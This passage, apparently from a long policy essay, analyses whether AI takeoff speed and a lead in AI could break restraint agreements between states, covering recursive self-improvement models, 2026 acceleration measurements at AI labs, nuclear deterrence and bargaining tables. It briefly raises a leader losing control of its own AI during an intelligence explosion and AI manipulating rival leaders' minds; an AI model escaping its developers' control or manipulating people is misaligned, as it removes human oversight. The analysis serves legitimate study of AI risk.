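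Once the players had some experience, those in the declining position rejected 51 percent of first-round offers when the future mattered little and 63 percent when it mattered more. Rejection led to a costly lottery, the game's equivalent of war. The difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = .08), but it was clearer among offers above half the prize, where the rates were 45 and 61 percent. The model predicted no fights when the future mattered little, so something else must have influenced many players. They may have been put off by the offers, which averaged 0.63 of the prize instead of the predicted 0.73. The experiment varied only how much the future mattered, and the shift took one round in every session, so it did not test whether a slower shift would have been safer.

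Outside the laboratory, short time horizons do not always make leaders cautious. *The Politics of Diversion* finds that leaders with short horizons behave more aggressively abroad, but only when they risk losing power by unconstitutional means. This fits the theory that insecure leaders use foreign conflicts to distract from trouble at home. The finding concerns the use of force in general, so it doesn't contradict Edelstein's account of how leaders respond to rising rivals. But a leader whose horizon is too short to justify a preventive war may still have other reasons to go to war.

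A single yearly discount rate may also not describe how leaders think. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, note that political scientists have mostly borrowed the standard model from economics, in which each further year of delay reduces value by the same proportion. People's actual choices depart from this model in known ways. They often discount the next year steeply and later years much less. If leaders did the same, even a short delay would make a shift worry them somewhat less, but a shift that took decades would worry them more than the table implies.

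People who seem impatient may instead doubt that a delayed benefit will arrive. *Why do citizens discount the future* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment on public attitudes to policies whose benefits arrive late. People valued delayed benefits less, largely because they were unsure that the policies would work as described or that politicians would stick to them. The experiment found little evidence of impatience itself. Leaders judging a rival's AI programme are in a very different position from citizens judging domestic policies, but if leaders discount for the same reason, their discount rate will fall as the evidence improves.

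*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war. But they might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, rapidly improving itself. A slow shift would be less safe than the table suggests if it gave a sceptical government several years to become convinced.

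Rapid economic growth could remove the remaining protection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that if AI makes economies grow enormously, sums that look very large today may seem trivial later. Patell and Guest worry that penalties the United States accepted while weaker would no longer deter it once it was powerful. This growth would also make early concessions less valuable to a declining state, because most of what there was to divide would come later.

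All the figures above assume that the stakes stay at 100 a year. Growth of 3 percent a year would cancel most of the 4 percent discount and lower the threshold for a ten-year shift from 0.88 to 0.65. If the stakes grew as fast as the states discounted them, a slow shift would be as dangerous as a sudden one of the same size. The effect would be weaker if states valued extra wealth less as they became richer. But a government that expected to lose its independence might consider that loss just as serious even if it was ten years away.

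## How fast and how far takeoff models let a lead grow

When AI progress speeds up, a rival that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability, so a faster power shift is also a larger one. A fast takeoff could therefore break a deal by making the shift larger, even where speed by itself makes little difference.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind the other. If the inputs to capability (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grow tenfold a year, the leader has 3.2 times the laggard's inputs, and if they grow a thousandfold a year, it has 32 times as much. In general, when inputs grow by a factor of G a year, a developer with a lead of m months has G^(m/12) times the laggard's inputs.

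| Lead | 3.3-fold growth a year | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two slowest rates match estimates of how fast the "time horizon" of AI models has grown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses this term for the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. This change increased the gap produced by a six-month lead from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold, although the laggard was still six months behind. Thousandfold growth a year would require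 a doubling about every five weeks.

The ratio applies only to the quantity growing at the stated rate. Having 32 times the inputs doesn't make a developer's system 32 times as good, and there is no agreed scale for measuring such a difference.

### Defining fast and slow

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels are hard to apply because nobody has settled what marks the beginning and end of a takeoff.

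Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measurable test of takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

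*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the test can also miss gradual progress. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of the economy and quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output grows by only about half in the first four and a half years, then doubles in the next year. By Christiano's test this is not a slow takeoff, even though AI grew at the same percentage rate throughout. A government that watched only economic statistics would see very little change until the last year or so.

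For this reason, most later work measures takeoff by what AI can do or by how fast AI research moves.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Arguments for a fast takeoff usually rest on a feedback loop. Researchers find better algorithms, so the same computing power yields more capable AI. That AI then does more of the research, so the next improvement arrives sooner. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement tends to take more work than the last.

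The usual yardstick for this progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system to a given standard. By one measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a little over 2.5-fold a year.

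Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the speed of that research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next takes 9 months, the one after that less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs exactly twice the work, every doubling takes 12 months. If each needs 2.5 times the work, the doublings take 12, 15 and then almost 19 months, and progress keeps slowing.

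Whether progress accelerates or fades has a large effect on a lead. In both cases, a six-month lead initially puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. In the accelerating case, the same six-month lead amounts to a factor of 17 by the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, a little less than four years in. In the fading case, the factor drops to 1.14 by the fifth doubling.

A standard model from the economics of innovation, due to Charles Jones, expresses the same contest between effort and difficulty. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

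dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies the labour in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is greater than β. In other words, the returns to research effort, λ/β, have to exceed 1, so that doubling the effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. In the example, λ is 1, and the returns are 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.76 in the fading one.

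Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to cases in which people still do part of the work. They ask how much faster research becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. The direct effect is usually weak because ideas get harder to find, and the rest of the effect comes through more capable AI. If the total exceeds 1 percent, acceleration is self-sustaining and would continue even if nobody added researchers or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1 percent, and steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

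Full automation of AI research therefore isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. If β is large enough, progress will slow down even when machines do all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought instead that one would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives nearly the same threshold in a different way. The model's "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small extra gain in capability produces a bigger one in the next generation of systems. More money, chips or researchers speed up progress in this model without changing the number, so rapid progress does not prove that the feedback has passed the threshold, and a process that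 has passed it may look ordinary at first.

In Burtsev's model, the time needed to turn an improvement into a working successor also limits how fast a lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a small advantage can grow by at most half in each development cycle, however intense the research. A developer that is 2 percent ahead would be at most 3 percent ahead a year later if cycles took a year, but could be about 10 percent ahead if they took three months.

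Finally, Burtsev lets improvements spread between developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two similar developers gets 0.7 from its own feedback and 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1 and pass it. The gap between them still closes, because it depends on the difference between the two figures, 0.3, which is below the threshold. A takeoff can therefore be self-amplifying while the lead shrinks, if enough of each advance reaches the rival through publication, copying or theft.

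### Bottlenecks and limits

The simple loop treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of computing power. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster.

A shortage slows progress less if something else can replace the scarce input. An AI with good judgement might make up for scarce chips by picking the few experiments worth running. But if every promising idea needs its own large training run, having ten times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible shortages, including human judgement, high-quality data and the computing power needed to run the AI researchers themselves. They also point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing power,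 and that a lack of electricity or capital could slow that growth.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves: software, chip technology or chip production. Better software can run on existing chips, so the software loop can move quickly. Better chip designs have to be manufactured, and producing far more chips means building new factories. The two chip loops would therefore start more slowly, but they would remove the chip shortage that might stall the software loop. The paper estimates that with all three loops running, effective computing power could grow by 20 to 30 powers of ten before reaching physical limits.

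They expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power by default in a single company or country, whereas one that needed chip factories and their suppliers would involve many countries. A laggard that supplied one of those factories would then keep more of its bargaining power.

A limit on how far AI can improve also caps the lead. If software improvements ran out after a hundredfold gain, a laggard that had made none of them would be behind by a factor of 100 at most, and it could catch up once the leader had stopped. Progress may also slow before the limit because further improvements get harder. Burtsev's reference scenario places human-level AI halfway to the limit of the current approach and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. With steady research effort and no feedback, going from human-level AI to superintelligence then takes three times as long as reaching human-level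 AI. These positions are arbitrary, but any feedback would have to overcome this kind of slowdown before it could shorten the takeoff.

### What the forecasting models output

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an early quantitative model of AI takeoff in 2023. He explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the model assumes capabilities rise continuously with computing power for training and with work on algorithms. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports its central result, that AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

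A one-year lead would matter a lot in this forecast, even though progress is gradual. If the share of jobs AI can do rose evenly, a one-year lead would put the leader about 27 percentage points ahead of the laggard. If the same rise took thirty years, the leader would be less than 3 points ahead. At the end of Davidson's path, the leader might have superhuman AI when the laggard's AI could only just do every human job.

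GATE, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, focuses more on the economy. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. The extra output then pays for further investment, although very rapid investment is costly. GATE can show how quickly automation and growth might reinforce each other, but it models a single economy and so has no leader or laggard.

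Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated about a 60 percent chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. If inputs had been growing tenfold a year, three years' growth in one year would be a thousandfold increase, and a six-month lead would be worth the factor of 32 in the table. These probabilities are guesses informed by a model whose most important parameters, including the returns to research effort, are poorly known. They also apply to a period after AI has taken over AI research.

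The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, updated its model in December 2025. In the model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement researchers use to decide what to try. The model then tracks the resulting feedback. The updated version predicts full automation of coding several years later than the previous one did, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Measurements published in 2026 give reason to doubt that assumption.

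Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise productivity 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold rise needed. They stress that the data are thin and that the return per point has been growing, so the gap could soon close.

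They also say that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills needed to make algorithms more efficient without improving as quickly at other valuable work. A leader could then pull far ahead on research benchmarks while its advantage elsewhere grew much more slowly.

### What researchers measured in 2026

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

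METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

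METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for how long the acceleration will last.

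These estimates imply that a lead of a given number of months could be worth much more than before. Suppose inputs had been growing tenfold a year, and that doubling the pace of progress means two tenfold increases a year instead of one. A six-month lead would then be worth a factor of 10, up from 3.2. Across METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, it would be worth a factor of between 3.5 and 28. If only the leader had sped up, the lead would also grow in months. With the leader at double the old pace, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace would, after twelve months, be behind by a year of progress at the rival's pace.

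Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding to estimate the productivity gain required. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but Cotra warns that substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

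Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result does not establish that it will compound. Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing too, so AI can double the pace of research and still fall short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But the 9 percent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues predates METR's assessment and averages over a period in which the return was rising, so the current figure may be higher.

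OpenAI's results show where people still slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments, and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

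*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running trained models. In the example where people did a tenth of the work, even perfect performance on the rest could make research at most ten times faster. The amount of work left in the agents' weakest areas is therefore a better guide to the pace of research than their average success rate.

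Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique of that kind can speed up progress without AI itself speeding up AI research, and its effect may wear off once every developer has adopted it.

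The public record may also lag behind what leading companies have. Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and a rival government would not normally see those.

### From capability to the odds of a conflict

Most of these models estimate capability, automation or economic growth. None estimates the rising state's chance of winning a conflict or the share of the stakes that a conflict would destroy, which determine whether a deal can hold. A 32-fold advantage in inputs might reverse the odds of winning a war, or it might barely change them, for instance if both sides could still destroy each other with nuclear weapons. The models also mostly track a single developer or economy, so the lead calculations above assume that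 the laggard follows the leader's path a fixed number of months behind and that neither side acts to change the gap.

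## Whether an AI lead becomes power over a rival

A lead in AI matters to a restraint agreement only if it changes what the leader can take from its rival by force or threats. Many writers on AI expect that whoever gets far enough ahead will be able to dominate everyone else. Their reasoning relies on the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995, but Fearon doubts that it applies here.

### The winner-take-all argument

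The argument begins with one state pulling far ahead, usually because AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this view to several writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. A few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than people.

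The leader then uses its AI to gain advantages its rival can't match, such as new weapons, cyberattacks that disable the rival's forces, or an economy that outgrows all others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs.

Unlike the Aztecs, a rival today may have nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after absorbing an attack has a second-strike capability, which deters even much stronger states from attacking it. The winner of an AI race could take all only if its AI also overcame this deterrent, which Aschenbrenner expects it would.

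The last step in the argument is that the winner cannot bind itself to keep its promises. It could promise to share the wealth that superintelligence creates, and its rival might accept, since even a small share would be better than a nuclear war. But states usually keep such promises because breaking them brings sanctions, lost trade or retaliation, and none of these would hurt a state that dominated all the others. In principle, the leader could build an AI that refused to help it subjugate anyone, but the rival would have to verify the design and trust the leader not to replace it.

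*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds these assumptions into a model of an AI race and compares the result with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attack itself. Leaving I aside, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize as large as the damage. At 90 percent, the prize need only be a ninth as large, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. In the model's AI race, the loser gets almost nothing and cannot retaliate, so fear of retaliation no longer holds anyone back. The model takes it for granted that an AI lead removes the second strike, and that is the assumption Fearon disputes.

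### Fearon's reply

Fearon replies in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but Fearon uses the term for everything from current models to superintelligence.

Fearon objects that if AI can do anything that physics permits, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere. Racing to be first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon finds it more useful to ask what superintelligence would still struggle to do. It could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private, or forecast events that depend on countless small interactions it cannot observe. A country would also have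 to fund and manufacture a brilliantly designed weapon, and train its military to use it, before the design changed any battle.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they were launched or stop them all afterwards. A disarming strike means hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

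A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 110 submarines and launchers, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. If each attack has a 95 percent chance of success, the attacker destroys all 110 targets about once in 280 attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds a third of the time, and at 99.9 percent nine times in ten. An air force might practise against a single launcher often enough to know that its chances were good, but it would struggle to tell 99 percent from 99.9. In practice, failures would not be independent, since one wrong assumption could make every attack fail.

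The rival can also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air or moving its submarines into large lakes, where hostile navies cannot follow. Cyberattacks would probably disable the rival's command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A near-perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Attackers can use decoys, make their missiles change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Worry about American missile defence seems to have been one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon appears to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

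Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that finding every weapon may be an intractable problem for any computer, even a quantum one. The attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of sensors while the defender adds decoys and false signals. Such limits often apply only to exact answers in the hardest cases, and approximate answers are good enough for many purposes. But an approximate answer is much less useful in a disarming strike, because a single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

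That figure comes from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who discussed the problem with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They also expect deterrence to survive if AI progresses gradually, though Winter-Levy would not go as far as Geist. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe the claim and stake the country on it.

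Fearon's last point is that nuclear weapons made a state's security depend less on its wealth. Before them, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population and economy. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven boom that made the United States many times richer would not change this.

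Fearon compares a conflict between pre-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the sides bid by running risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue in dispute may outbid the stronger one. A lead in AI would make a state stronger without making it care more about the issue.

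In terms of Powell's condition, a secure arsenal keeps conflict very damaging after the power shift as well as before it. The declining state can then count on decent terms later, because the rising state will still have much to lose from a fight. Fearon therefore accepts the logic of the commitment problem but denies that AI would shift power enough to matter between well-armed nuclear states.

Fearon acknowledges that this reply would fail if an AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers, and that other methods may exist that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This objection weakens any list of things AI cannot do. It has less force against the point about testing, because a government would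 still have to risk its own cities on a method it had never tried and perhaps did not understand.

### Whether the lead gets that far

The winner-take-all argument could also fail for a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the argument seems to assume some level of AI that beats every lower level, including the one just below. Power may instead grow with the size of the gap, so a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

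Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss the possibility that military strength will still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons. If robotics progresses slowly, a state with superb software may be unable to build them fast enough. Theft and sabotage could also keep the gap small.

The leader also has to stay in control of its own AI. An intelligence explosion is the most obvious way to gain a huge lead, but it would also leave less time to make the systems safe. If the leader lost control of them, no state would have a decisive strategic advantage.

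Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model how these doubts affect the temptation to defect, using payoffs in which only the order matters. On the usual view of the race, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because domination is less certain, and the payoff when both race to 1, because of the dangers. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back no longer gains by racing. A state that expects its rival to race is still better off racing too.

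### Whether AI could make hiding too expensive

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, while its rival's costs stay the same.

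The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites might detect the surface wakes of submarines and follow mobile launchers. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then track them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived a disarming strike. More accurate weapons would need smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make an attacker less reluctant on moral grounds to launch one.

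The cost estimates are the weak point. At the two rocket companies Pimpale looks at, research and administration make up half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that this is possible because many components are expensive mostly due to design and testing, but it would take much more than automating office work. Even a tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's example of a reversal, in which the interceptor costs $100,000, requires a hundredfold fall. The attacker can also use decoys, which are much cheaper than missiles.

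Pimpale also does not address smuggled bombs or long-range torpedoes, which would get past a shield designed for missiles. But the argument does show that Fearon's countermeasures cost money, and that a poorer laggard might be unable to keep funding them.

A state that lags in AI might also be unable to update its weapons in time. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, doubt that weapons programs could keep up if AI sped up science. They note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

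But some countermeasures take much less time than building a new submarine. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy suggests making launchers drive faster. A state with many mobile launchers could therefore respond to better surveillance within months. Britain, whose entire nuclear force is on submarines, would have fewer quick countermeasures if the oceans became easier to search.

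According to Winter-Levy, the danger depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, it opens windows of vulnerability. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. A fast takeoff could open a wider window, especially if the breakthrough were in software that analysed data the leader already collected, because a rival would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean but might miss a better algorithm. The leader would still have to plan a strike, and its government would have to decide to launch it. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it.

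### What a leader could still gain

If Fearon is right, a leader in AI could not conquer China, Russia or the United States, but it might still gain enough to make breaking an agreement attractive.

States often fight over things less vital than survival. Fearon accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent would not risk its cities to keep. Better targeting could, for example, help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that such systems will favour defenders once both sides have them, because attackers must expose themselves as they advance. But even a temporary advantage could decide who held an island.

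The leading state might also become bolder in a crisis. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over the value of destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal. Most academic theorists think it would be worth little, since the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. US policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the leading state's government thinks this way, AI that merely improved a first strike's odds of success would let it bid higher in Fearon's auction. The rival might then give way on Taiwan or on the terms of an AI agreement without any fighting.

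Retaliation also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could help produce cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that nobody can trace. The threat of a second strike does little to deter a state that expects to escape blame.

Even when repairing a deterrent works, states would pay for more warheads, decoys and submarines, and some repairs are dangerous. Winter-Levy gives the example of a state that lets junior officers launch missiles because it fears losing contact with them, which makes an accident more likely. By Powell's argument about the price of deterrence, peace is also less stable when it is more expensive to maintain. An agreement to limit surveillance satellites or interceptors could save both sides money, but Pimpale thinks the leader would have no reason to sign a treaty that helped only the laggard. In bargaining theory, the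 leader would have a reason to sign if the laggard could credibly threaten to attack or sabotage the leader's projects first.

Most states have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reply mostly doesn't apply to them. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and a much larger technological lead could help a state conquer many other countries. States without nuclear weapons are unlikely to start a preventive war against an AI superpower, because they would lose even if they attacked now. They would have more reason to steal its technology, join its alliance or build their own nuclear weapons.

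Fear of a disarming strike can cause harm even when such a strike is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

### Which shifts would break a deal

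Suppose a leader in AI starts with a one-in-three chance of prevailing over its rival, and its lead raises that chance within a year. Prevailing can mean making the rival back down, since conquest is unlikely between nuclear powers. If the lead improves conventional forces but leaves both nuclear arsenals secure, the chance might rise by 5 percentage points. It might rise by 30 points if the leader could destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons, and by 60 if it could destroy nearly all of them. Nobody has measured these effects, so the figures are only illustrations.

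The table applies Powell's condition with the earlier discount factor of 0.96. It shows the share of the stakes that a conflict would have to destroy for a deal to remain possible. That share depends on who keeps the surplus from avoiding war after the shift.

| Rise in the leader's chance of prevailing | Loss needed if the laggard keeps the surplus | Loss needed if the leader keeps it |
|---|---|---|
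| 0.05 | 3% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 93% |

If a conflict could settle the contest while destroying only 2 percent of what is at stake, all three shifts would break the deal. Secure arsenals make it very hard to win a final victory with so little destruction. Sabotage may destroy just as little, but it only delays the rival, so these figures don't apply to it.

If a limited war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, a rise of 0.3 or 0.6 would break the deal regardless of which side kept the surplus. A rise of 0.05 would break it only if the leader kept most of the surplus. An agreement between nuclear powers could fail this way if both expected a war over Taiwan to stay limited.

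If a nuclear war destroyed 90 percent, a deal would be possible at 0.05 and 0.3 under either assumption. At 0.6, a deal would be possible only if the laggard kept some of the surplus.

The table again assumes that a later conflict would be as destructive as one today. If AI let the leader defeat the laggard's deterrent and win a conflict next year that destroyed only 5 percent, the 36 percent in the last row would rise to 78 percent. This case does not arise if Fearon is right that retaliation will remain possible.

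Takeoff forecasts alone cannot establish which row of the table applies. Two analysts might agree that a six-month lead will give one state 32 times its rival's inputs to AI, yet expect rises of 0.05 and 0.6 because they disagree about submarines. The relationship between an AI lead and power over a rival may also be far from smooth. In the example with 110 targets, raising each attack's chance of success from 95 to 99 percent increased the chance of a disarming strike from almost nothing to a third, and a further gain of less than one percentage point increased it to 90 percent. If the rival then built enough convincing decoys to give the attacker ten times as many targets, the chance would fall back to a third, even though the leader's AI was as good as before.

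## How long an AI lead would last

Most of the calculations so far assume that the leader's chance of winning stays high once it has risen. But a laggard can build decoys, copy the leader's methods or steal its models, and the lead may then fade. A fading lead can still cause a deal to break down, but the leader may be the one tempted to defect.

### A lead that lasts and a lead that fades

Suppose two states divide 100 a year for three years and value each year equally. A war settles the division for all the remaining years and destroys a tenth of what is left to divide. Each state has an even chance of winning in the first year. In the second, new AI raises the leader's chance to 95 percent.

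If the lead is permanent, the laggard's best time to attack is the first year, when attacking is worth 135 to it (half of 270). If it waits, the leader will be able to take 171 of the remaining 200 by force, so it can credibly promise the laggard only 29. Even if the leader hands over the whole of the first year's 100, peace is worth just 129 to the laggard, so the laggard attacks. The leader is in no hurry, because it will be as strong in the third year as in the second.

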